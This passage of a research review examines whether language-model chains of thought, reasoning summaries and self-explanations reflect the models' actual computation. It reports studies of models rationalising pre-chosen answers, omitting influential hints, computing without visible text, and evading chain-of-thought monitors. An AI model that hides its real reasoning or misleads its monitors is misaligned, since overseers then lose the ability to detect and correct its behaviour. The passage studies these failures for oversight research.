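Faulty recall might also explain some of the contradictions. Changing the order of the names might change which facts the model recalls, so its chain could accurately show how it reached its answer, even if it used a wrong release date. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. In about 18%, the model kept its facts and changed its argument, as it did with the river, and faulty recall can't explain those pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity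 partly encodes its lean towards Yes or No before the reasoning starts. There is therefore good evidence for some pairs that the model justified an answer it had already chosen, but only suggestive evidence for the rest.

The same researchers also found that, on hard mathematics problems, a model can reach the right answer by reasoning that doesn't support it. One competition problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n above 1. Its answer, n = 1, was right, but it had written no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it marked the step as invalid. Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developers.

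Chains of thought can also mislead by leaving things out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, where the chain contained no false reason, but a reader could not have predicted the model's action from it. Interpretability tools, which expose a model's internal activity, gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone.

### When the model settles on its answer

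A chain of thought usually reads as if the model is still deciding on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is by trying to determine the final answer partway through reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. The study used three methods: a probe predicted the answer from the model's hidden states, a prompt forced the model to answer immediately, and a second model read only the text and judged whether it had indicated an answer yet.

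On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that relies mostly on recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader could name the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how fast the probe improved and how fast the reader did. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two tests differed less, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its internal state even on many hard questions.

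One MMLU-Redux question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python code, by contrast, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 discussed the options. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question concerned Python 3 and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed too.

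Boppana and colleagues argue that moments like this one reflect real changes of mind. R1's MMLU-Redux traces contained backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisations about 4.5 times per 100 steps when the probe's confidence started low or dipped, and 2 times per 100 when it stayed high throughout. This supports their argument, but there was still plenty of apparent reconsideration when nothing seemed to be in doubt. These passages also didn't reliably occur near changes in the probe's output. If a model writes "wait", the question was probably harder for it than usual, but it may not have changed its mind at that point.

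Li and colleagues found a similar delay when they compared the internal signs of an answer with its appearance in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine open models and seven sets of questions. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% occurred where the internal signal had stopped changing but the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it more. Much of this late text therefore seems to have had no effect on the answer.

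The 61.9% is a rough figure. On one set of questions, MMLU-Pro, agreement was about 90% for the Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, but 19% for the one with 14 billion. The middle-sized model seems unlikely to reason so differently from the other two, and something like the format of its answers may be affecting the measure. The method also counts an answer as stated once its text appears anywhere in the trace, even if the model is only listing the options.

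A model can settle on an answer early and keep writing, so a long chain of thought is not reliable evidence of careful reasoning. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's MMLU-Redux traces as soon as their probe reached 95% confidence. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy, so most of what R1 wrote on those questions made little difference to whether it was right.

### Which steps made a difference

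Even when a trace affected the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. In the geometry problem from Du and colleagues, two self-checks are worded almost identically. The check on the set-up changed nothing, but the check on point A exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

In mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B answered with its thinking mode off, fewer than 2% of steps changed the probability of the final answer by a clear margin. Du and colleagues asked larger language models to find these steps by reading the text. The best model did better than chance but reached about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the data allowed.

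Training judges for the task helped, mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues looked at the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained judges ranked highest. In traces with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in traces with right answers. Part of the difference may come from an easy pattern, since the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one where the model states its answer. The judges had at most 32 billion weights, and the largest commercial models might do better. But making the trained judges larger hardly helped, which suggests that much of the information needed to identify consequential steps isn't in the text.

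Du and colleagues also examined how likely Qwen3-1.7B was to reach the right answer at each point in its reasoning. With thinking mode off, 24% of its responses were likely to be right from the first step to the last, compared with 61% with thinking mode on. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

That conclusion doesn't follow from the measurement. The probability at the first step was estimated by letting the model reason to an answer many times. A high probability therefore shows that the model usually succeeds if it is allowed to think, not that it has the answer before it starts. The analysis also left out thinking traces of more than 600 steps, nearly a fifth of the total, which probably came from harder problems.

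Another result from Qwen3-1.7B is better evidence that some reasoning is superfluous. When the model judged everyday disputes, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that had a detectable effect on the answer. When the researchers added a cue suggesting an answer, 15% did. In the other 85%, even steps that mentioned the cue had no detectable effect. A chain of thought can therefore pass a cue test by mentioning the cue and still contribute nothing to the answer.

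### Computation that leaves no text

Models can also do a surprising amount without writing any reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. In one condition, the models had to answer immediately. In a second, the researchers put the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. This filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them.

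| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit when they gave a 2023 model rows of dots. In 2026, filler helped only some models, and its effect depended on the task. The largest gain was on nested arithmetic, where Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61.7% to 91.7%. However, the researchers couldn't insert the filler into that model's answers themselves, and they warn that its results, like those of GPT-5.5, may reflect which answers they were able to count.

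Baherwani and colleagues found some evidence that a model works through the problem during filler text, such as counting to 100. In Qwen3-235B, they could read information about the correct answer from the hidden states over one kind of filler. But in another test on the same model, filler still improved multiplication when they prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question, so something other than extra work on the problem must have helped there. The gains from filler were small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning.

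The columns without filler are more informative about chains of thought. If GPT-5.5 can multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly without written working, we can't assume that it uses the working it writes when asked. That working might describe what the model did, or it might be a textbook method, like Claude's account of carrying the 1.

### When the model needs to write its steps down

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that helps compute it. If a task needs more sequential work than a model can do for a single token, the model must write out intermediate results that the answer depends on, which gives a reader a chance of seeing them.

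This argument fits much of the evidence. R1's text kept up with its internal state on hard science questions but not on easy recall questions. The gap between text and internal state was also smaller in smaller models, which should need more help from writing. Boppana and colleagues compared versions of R1 of different sizes on MMLU-Redux. At the beginning of the trace, their probe predicted the final answer much more accurately in the largest model than in the smallest, where it was near chance. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in almost every response to hard competition problems, but in far fewer responses to school-level ones.

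*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same difference inside Qwen 3-4B. The model had to decide whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful, and the researchers inserted flawed reasoning halfway through its chain of thought. The effect on an internal safety-related signal soon faded in easy cases but lasted for several steps in hard ones. However, the researchers had defined hard cases as those where the flawed reasoning damaged the model's decision, so some lasting internal effect was to be expected. The result is better evidence about where the text affects the model than about whether difficulty makes the text faithful.

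Li and colleagues' study of nine models seems to weigh against the necessity argument. It compared when a model internally committed to an answer with when it wrote that answer. Across 35 combinations of model and question set, the two tended to match less closely where chains of thought improved accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42). However, much of this correlation came from one set of planning puzzles, ProsQA, and a correlation based only on rank order was not significant. The result also doesn't directly contradict the necessity argument. A model might need its first ten written steps to solve a puzzle, settle on the answer at step 10, and state it at step 20. The timing would match poorly even though the model needed those steps to reach the answer.

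A more serious limit of the argument is that a task may require some written steps without requiring the model to write down everything that influences it. A model needs intermediate products for long multiplication, but it can prefer No to Yes, or accept a user's suggestion, without writing any steps. So even on a difficult problem, where the chain of thought may reliably record the calculation, we should expect it to omit hints and biases that led the model to choose that calculation.

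Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. A model may need no written working for a problem that took its predecessor a page. Unless people give new models correspondingly harder problems, more of the reasoning those models write will be optional.

### Detecting problems without a full account

People who supervise models often need to know only specific facts, such as whether the model used a leaked answer or is trying to do something harmful. Monitorability is how well someone can detect such facts from the model's chain of thought and outputs. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a chain that omits most of the computation can still reveal them.

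A chain of thought can reveal that a model used a hint it didn't mention if the written steps don't lead to the answer. Suppose a user suggests that the answer is 60, and the model's steps arrive at 50, but it answers 60. An observer can guess that the suggestion played a part. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, found that such mismatches helped monitors detect the use of hints in school mathematics, where monitors that read the steps could match a probe of the model's internal activity. The steps helped less on common-sense questions, where many different arguments can support the same answer.

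Ferreira and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights to rely on hints, so their results may not carry over to large commercial models. The results do show that monitorability depends on the task and on the information available to the monitor. Some of the models replaced written steps with internal states, and a monitor with access to the internal activity could still often detect the hint.

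Monitorability is therefore a sufficient aim for many purposes, but it gives limited reassurance when a monitor finds nothing. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using chains of thought to discount unreliable answers, not to certify good ones. A visible contradiction is a stronger reason to reject an answer than a chain with no visible flaws is to accept one. Both of Gemini's arguments about the river, for example, seemed sound until someone compared them. A monitor can also find nothing because it is looking for the wrong thing.

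Most of the independent evidence comes from open models or from commercial models that their developers have since replaced, so it provides little direct information about the strongest systems of late 2026. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that monitorability had decreased. Under the necessity argument, a decrease would be expected if the new model can do more of its work before writing anything, but changes in training or in the style of its reasoning could have the same effect. The cause matters because harder test problems might restore some monitorability if the model can now solve the old ones without writing out its reasoning, but they wouldn't help if it has stopped writing down steps that it still uses.

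## What do summaries of a chain of thought leave out?

Most tests of written reasoning need the full chain of thought, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now show users of their leading commercial models only a summary of it, or nothing. Someone reading a summary depends on both the model's account of its computation and a summariser's account of what the model wrote.

### What the main providers show

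The three companies set out their rules in guides for developers, who send requests to the models from their own programs.

Anthropic no longer returns the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes a summary, which the company says preserves the "key ideas" of the reasoning. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, developers get an empty block unless they ask for the summary, and they pay for the full reasoning either way. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned all its reasoning, and customers who needed the full text from Claude 4 models could contact the sales team.

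OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of the models it hosts and sends a summary only to developers who request one, according to its *Reasoning models*. Its open models are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who host those models can pass the raw text on to their users.

Google's Gemini models return only the final answer by default. Developers can turn on what Google's guide *Gemini thinking* calls thought summaries, but the raw thoughts stay hidden. The Japanese version, *Gemini の思考*, says a summary can be empty, for instance when a simple request needed little reasoning.

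Readers could easily mistake a summary for the reasoning itself. In one of OpenAI's sample responses, to a question about the capital of France, the summary is in the first person and includes the thought that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm. It doesn't show where the summariser shortened the original, or by how much.

### Why they withhold the full text

When OpenAI introduced the reasoning model o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), it gave user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as reasons for withholding the text. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train on its models' reasoning. He builds software on such models and was unhappy with the decision. In its current guide, OpenAI says that it withholds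 the text but not why.

Anthropic's stated reason for summarising reasoning is "preventing misuse", without specifying what kind. Google's guides give no reason, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) suggests one. It describes attempts to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, as a way of copying the model's abilities through distillation. The same passage mentions that Google typically summarises reasoning traces before users see them.

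If the monitoring argument is right, secrecy could make the chain of thought more faithful. OpenAI argued that a chain is useful for monitoring only if the model can write it freely, so the company shouldn't train it to follow policy or please users. It also didn't want to show users a chain without that training. A company that displayed every chain would have a commercial reason to make the text presentable. This is a reason to keep raw chains from the general public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from independent evaluators, who don't need them to be presentable.

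### Two ways to lose the reasoning

A summary can accurately report a trace that misdescribes the model's computation, and it can also omit something the trace got right. Suppose a model writes that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, and the summariser reports that it "added the columns and carried". The summary matches the trace, but the trace is wrong if the model used an estimate and a table of last digits, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Or suppose the model correctly writes that it chose 60 because the user suggested it. If the summariser leaves that sentence out, readers of the summary won't learn the cause, even though the trace stated it.

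A summary can also be less misleading than the full trace. On the "New World Order" question, DeepSeek's R1 went through the options three times after apparently settling on an answer. Summarizing this as R1 recalling the term and choosing the matching option would give a more accurate impression of how it reached the answer, but would leave out the repetition that might have made a careful reader suspicious.

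Summaries could remove other useful clues, such as a mismatch between the steps and the answer. For example, the steps might lead to 50 while the model answers 60. A summariser meant to produce a coherent account might omit the calculation or hide the mismatch. The original would then be more informative than the summary, even though it would look worse.

The chain of thought may be part of the model's computation. Anthropic says that the thinking model never receives the summary, so the summary can describe the reasoning but can never have contributed to it.

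### A summary cannot add information

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes part of this exact. Let X be the model's computation, T the trace and S the summary. If the summariser works only from the trace, the three form a chain:

X → T → S

The arrows mean that, once the trace is fixed, the summary doesn't depend any further on the computation. The mutual information I(X; T) is the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the computation, measured in bits. The inequality is:

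I(X; S) ≤ I(X; T)

In words, a summary made only from the trace cannot carry more information about the computation than the trace does. To see why, split up the information that both texts carry together in two ways:

I(X; T, S) = I(X; T) + I(X; S | T)

I(X; T, S) = I(X; S) + I(X; T | S)

The term I(X; S | T) is what the summary would add for someone who already knew the trace. It is zero, because the summariser had nothing else to work from. So:

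I(X; T) = I(X; S) + I(X; T | S)

The last term measures how much more someone who had read the summary could learn about the computation from the trace. It can't be negative, which proves the inequality, but it can be zero, so shortening a text doesn't always lose information. For example, a summariser that cut only exact repetitions would lose little or nothing.

The condition "only from the trace" matters because a summariser with access to the model's internal activity could report things that the trace left out. A summariser that sees the question and final answer as well as the trace has no such advantage over a reader who also has the question and answer.

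*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a chain of thought as complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer once we know the chain. A summary of a complete chain can fail this test. If the chain mentions a suggestion from the user and the summary leaves it out, someone who has read only the summary would still learn something about the answer from the prompt.

The inequality describes what an ideal reader with unlimited time could extract, but real readers have less time. OpenAI says that its models may use tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem. Suppose a trace mentions a decisive cue once, at a random point. A reader who has time for only a tenth of the trace has a 10% chance of seeing the mention. If summaries keep 70% of such mentions and she can read a whole summary, her chance rises to 70%, so the summary is more useful to her even though the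 trace contains more information. This advantage is much smaller for an automated monitor, which can read the whole trace.

### What happens to a cue on the way

Suppose a cue decided a model's answer to each of 100 questions. If the cue appears in 40 of the chains of thought and the summariser keeps it in 70% of those, it appears in 28 summaries. It is missing from the other 72, in 60 cases because it was never in the chain of thought and in 12 because the summariser left it out.

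If a model's traces mention a cue 40% of the time and the summariser keeps 70% of those mentions, 28% of the summaries will mention the cue. The figure would be the same if the traces mentioned it 80% of the time and the summariser kept 35% of the mentions. Someone who sees only the summaries can't distinguish the two cases, even though the traces mention the cue twice as often in the second.

We can also measure the loss in bits. If we add another 100 questions with the same cue in the prompt, where the cue made no difference to the answer and no trace or summary mentions it, we start with one bit of uncertainty about whether the cue decided a given answer. Learning whether the trace mentions the cue removes 0.24 bits of that uncertainty on average, and learning whether the summary mentions it removes 0.16 bits.

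Summaries that often mention the cue can still be uninformative. A summariser that sees the question could report the cue every time, whether or not the trace mentions it. It would mention the cue in all 100 summaries of the cue-driven answers, which looks like perfect faithfulness, but also in the other 100. Readers couldn't tell from the mentions which answers the cue decided. Researchers who test summaries therefore need to include cases in which the cue was present but had no effect.

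### Evidence on real summaries

There is little direct evidence on how well commercial summaries match their traces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) reports that the hidden reasoning of commercial models was qualitatively more detailed than the summaries providers displayed. We would expect any summary to omit detail, and this finding doesn't establish whether the missing detail included anything that determined an answer.

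A summariser might also rearrange the steps, and their order can be evidence too. If a model states its answer first and derives it afterwards, a reader has some reason to suspect that the derivation was written to justify the answer. A summary that puts the derivation first removes that reason. It would also be useless for measuring how early the model settled on its answer.

Studies of other short texts show that disclosures in a chain of thought can easily disappear, which suggests that summaries could also lose a lot. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* found that when open reasoning models acknowledged a misleading hint in their chains of thought, they repeated the acknowledgement in the final answer only about 37% of the time. Summaries may not lose as much, because an answer has a different purpose from a summary and is written by the reasoning model itself.

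A summariser may also be unable to tell which steps to keep. Du and colleagues found that language models reading a trace are poor at picking out the steps that affected the answer, and a summariser with only the text faces much the same problem. It will probably keep the steps that look important, even if they made no difference to the answer.

Researchers could do a much better study with open models, because they can read the full traces. They could plant cues, have several models summarise the traces, and compare how many traces and how many summaries mention the cues. They could also check whether the summaries add reasons that the traces don't contain. The results would not apply directly to commercial products, whose summarisers have different instructions, but they would show how much the choice of summariser matters.

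### Scoring the summariser instead of the model

Outside researchers who grade the displayed reasoning of a commercial model are grading the work of both the model and the system that summarizes its reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights under three different prompts. They evaluated only the legal assessment in its final output because they considered the summary "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" and saw nothing reliable in it to score.

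Often there was no summary at all:

| Prompt | Average hidden reasoning (tokens) | Empty summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 1,709 | 50% |
| Steps written by a legal expert | 2,016 | 20% |
| Steps inferred from the court's own guide | 3,550 | 7% |

The prompts that led to more reasoning also produced more summaries. Three prompts are too few to establish a pattern, but a researcher who discarded the empty summaries could over-represent long reasoning in her sample and conclude that the model is more thorough than it is.

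A model may have reasoned even when its summary is empty, since GPT-5.4 used well over a thousand hidden tokens on average under every prompt. Ordinary software problems can cause empty summaries. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, contributors learned that o3 sometimes left out summaries when a request included tools. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced empty summaries on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under one of the available settings.

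Summarisers can also change while the model stays the same. Amazon Web Services, which sells access to Claude, warns in *Extended thinking* that the prompt for the summarising model may change. In the example of the 100 cues, if a new prompt made the summaries keep 90% of mentions instead of 70%, the mention rate in the summaries would rise from 28% to 36%. A researcher tracking the model over time might then report that it had become more faithful, although its traces had not changed.

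Outsiders can't run many of the standard tests. They can't cut a hidden trace short, insert an error into it or rerun the model from its tenth step, and they can't see the model's internal activity. They can still plant cues in the prompt and test whether a summary helps an observer predict the model's other answers. The second is a fair test of what users receive, but if the summary doesn't help, outsiders won't know whether the model or the summariser caused the failure.

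Outsiders can usually rely more on what a summary includes than on what it omits. If a summary mentions that the model followed a user's suggestion, the trace probably did too, unless the summariser tends to invent such remarks. If the summary doesn't mention it, the researcher shouldn't accuse the model of concealment, since in the example one in six summaries that omit the cue comes from a trace that mentioned it. Providers could make these results much easier to interpret without releasing raw traces, by measuring how often their summarisers keep mentions of planted cues and how often they invent them. If the summariser invented none and kept 70%, a researcher who found the cue in 28% of summaries could divide by 0.7 and estimate that 40% of the traces mentioned it.

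## What does a model's own explanation reveal about the model?

Someone who can't read a model's chain of thought can still ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, comes from the model that did the work, so it could include things that no summariser saw, but it could also be guesswork. According to *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), a model asked for an explanation returns statistically probable text "without access to the causal mechanisms it purports to describe". Models have learned from many explanations of diagnoses and hiring decisions, so they can give a sensible reason just by knowing what people usually say. Claude seems to have done this when it said it added numbers by carrying the 1.

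People also explain themselves this way. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the processes behind their judgements and may rely instead on general beliefs about how such judgements are made. In a later experiment, researchers asked participants to explain why they had chosen a face, but showed them one they hadn't chosen. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing it.

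An explanation based on general knowledge can still be accurate. If a model diagnoses heart disease from the factors most doctors use, a textbook explanation will describe the model fairly well. We therefore need to know whether explanations help an observer predict a model's behavior, and whether that help comes from information the model has about itself or from general knowledge.

### Do explanations help predict the model?

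The simulation test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covered 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models in January 2026. Five predictor models guessed each model's answers on 7,000 pairs of cases, with and without its explanations.

Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate. The normalized simulatability gain, the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered, ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 34.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28.4%. Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size, and longer reasoning hardly increased the gain.

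The predictors could not have done this well just by working out the right answers, because the models were often wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, was right on about two thirds of the cases with a known answer. Its explanations were informative about the model itself, including its mistakes.

The gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictions worse (−30.4%). Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the missing gain but not most of it. Qwen3-32B's gain was 35.6%, less than half the maximum possible given the randomness in its answers.

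Part of the improvement also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes that didn't happen. When a model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly expected it to change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, and 12% to 20% of the time with one. The predictors may have learned from the explanations which details didn't matter, but any text supporting the original answer might make a predictor expect that answer again. The two strongest predictors, which made fewer predictions, had less of this tendency and gained only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. On the normalized scale, the gains were roughly 24% and 34%, respectively.

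A model's stated confidence was a better guide to how much its explanation improved predictions than to whether its answer was right. Explanations given with high confidence improved predictions by 11.9 points, and those given with low confidence by 4.5. But high-confidence answers were right only 57% of the time, compared with 68% for low-confidence ones. Models rarely reported low confidence, so that comparison rests on relatively few cases.

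### Self-written reasons and measured influence

An explanation can come from outside the model. Feature attribution alters or removes parts of the input, measures how the output changes, and ranks the parts by their influence. A template can turn the result into words, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a particular sentence.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such statements with what models wrote about themselves. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights answered questions about short passages, some of which had no answer in the passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

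| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence plus influential words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

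Step-by-step reasoning predicted the model's behaviour best. An explanation that the model wrote after its answer was much less useful than naming the sentence that had most influenced that answer. When a language model reworded the measured evidence into smoother prose, most of the benefit disappeared.

Step-by-step reasoning may have scored highly partly because it contained facts about the passage. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would give a date. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. With this information, which was largely about the passage rather than the model, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

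*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to the user predicted their behaviour better than their raw reasoning traces. But the tasks and texts differed between the two studies. In this one, the traces were about five times as long as the explanations, which may have made the useful parts harder to find, and the models were told to list the factors that mattered most. The researchers also randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so many of the explanations could have influenced the answer, as a chain of thought can. The two studies don't show that one kind of text is always better, but they suggest that a brief justification after the answer is a poor choice, at least for small models answering questions about a passage.

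### Explanations from a different model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced a model's own explanations with explanations from a different family of models. If explanations work mainly by supplying general knowledge, this swap should have changed little.

For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than about two years, while Claude's emphasized that her salary and position were low for her age and degree. In the second case, the employee had a higher degree and had stayed for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer in the second case when they had that model's explanation, and were wrong when they had the other model's.

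Most cases were less clear-cut. Averaged within each family, models' own explanations produced gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, and the substitutes produced gains of 28.0% to 33.2%. The advantage of a model's own explanation was small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, but too consistent to be chance. A substitute therefore produced about nine tenths of the gain. Hong and Roth found something similar with step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. Most of what a predictor learns from an explanation seems to be about the case, or about how models usually treat such cases.

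The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to "privileged access", or information a model has about itself that outsiders lack. They conclude that this information can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because the substitute explanations came from models explaining their own answers. Claude had not tried to explain GPT-5.2 and had not seen its other decisions. An observer who had studied a thousand of those decisions might have noticed how much weight GPT-5.2 gives to time in the job, and predicted its decisions better than its own explanation did.

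A model's explanation could also be accurate without any self-examination. Suppose training has left GPT-5.2 with a strong association between short tenure and leaving a job. That association could separately produce its prediction about the saleswoman and its statement about her short tenure, and the two would agree because they have the same source.

Access to a hidden reasoning trace can't account for the whole advantage. Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such traces, had a 1.7-point advantage, and GPT-5.2 had an 8.9-point advantage with its reasoning turned off. But some of those models wrote the explanation before the answer, so the explanation may have helped determine the answer.

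### Can a model look inward?

A stronger test of privileged access lets the outside observer study the model first. *Don't Ask* (2026) summarises a 2024 result from Binder and colleagues, who reported that a model could predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on its outputs.

Predicting an answer doesn't require knowing the reasons for it. A model may be able to predict its answer through self-simulation, by silently working the answer out. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for introspection. The model must have privileged access, which self-simulation satisfies, and it must also perform some second-order computation, meaning that it monitors the process that produces its decisions.

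The same paper describes a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that addresses the objection about general knowledge. The researchers trained two models to make choices using randomly selected weights for different attributes. A model might have learned to give far more weight to a flat's ceiling height than to its price. General knowledge would not help anyone guess such weights, and models without the training could not guess them. The trained models made their choices and reported their weights in separate conversations, so they could not work out the weights from their choices. Their reports still correlated with the weights they actually used (0.54 and 0.50). These correlations account for only 25% to 30% of the variation, but general knowledge can't explain them.

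The models might still have learned a fact about themselves during training and later recalled it, without monitoring any decision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked for a closer connection between reports and decisions. In a similar set-up, models learned only to make decisions, and some of them could then report their preferences accurately. Those models represented their preferences in the same place as the apparent machinery for reporting them. The study used simple preferences and one family of models, and its method distinguishes accurate from inaccurate models only as groups, not individually. Even so, it is evidence that a report and a decision can share an internal cause.

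In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, who also worked on the addition study, inserted a pattern of activity associated with a concept into a model. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. A pattern for bread might make the model more likely to write "bread" without any introspection, but it wouldn't obviously make the model more likely to report that its thoughts had been altered, since bread has nothing to do with altered thoughts.

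*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the insertion about 20% of the time. Lindsey concluded that current models have a "limited, functional form" of introspective awareness, though he acknowledged that the setting is unlike anything models encounter in normal use. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists his criteria, which are that a report should be accurate, depend causally on the internal state, not be inferred from the model's own visible output, and come from an internal representation of that state. Ordinary tests of whether an explanation predicts behaviour mainly assess accuracy.

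Other researchers have reproduced the effect in open models, but it depends heavily on the prompt. In one *Latent Introspection* test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75.2% without background information and 37.9% after reading a document about introspection, while the same document helped a Qwen model. Inserting a pattern might also simply make a model more inclined to say yes. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) controlled for this in several ways and still found some evidence of introspection. As its title suggests, a model may be able to detect that something has changed without knowing what.

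This evidence falls far short of showing that a model can fully explain its reasoning. Noticing an inserted concept is much easier than identifying which facts about a patient produced a diagnosis and how they combined. Models can also have abilities without knowing that they have them. *Don't Ask* cites work in which models had grammatical knowledge but failed to report on it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) distinguishes describing one's outputs from describing the internal mechanisms behind them. Most of the positive evidence concerns outputs, preferences or single concepts, so it gives little support to a model's account of how it reasoned from one step to the next.

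### When explanations mislead

Explanations that help on average can still be badly wrong. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, about 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

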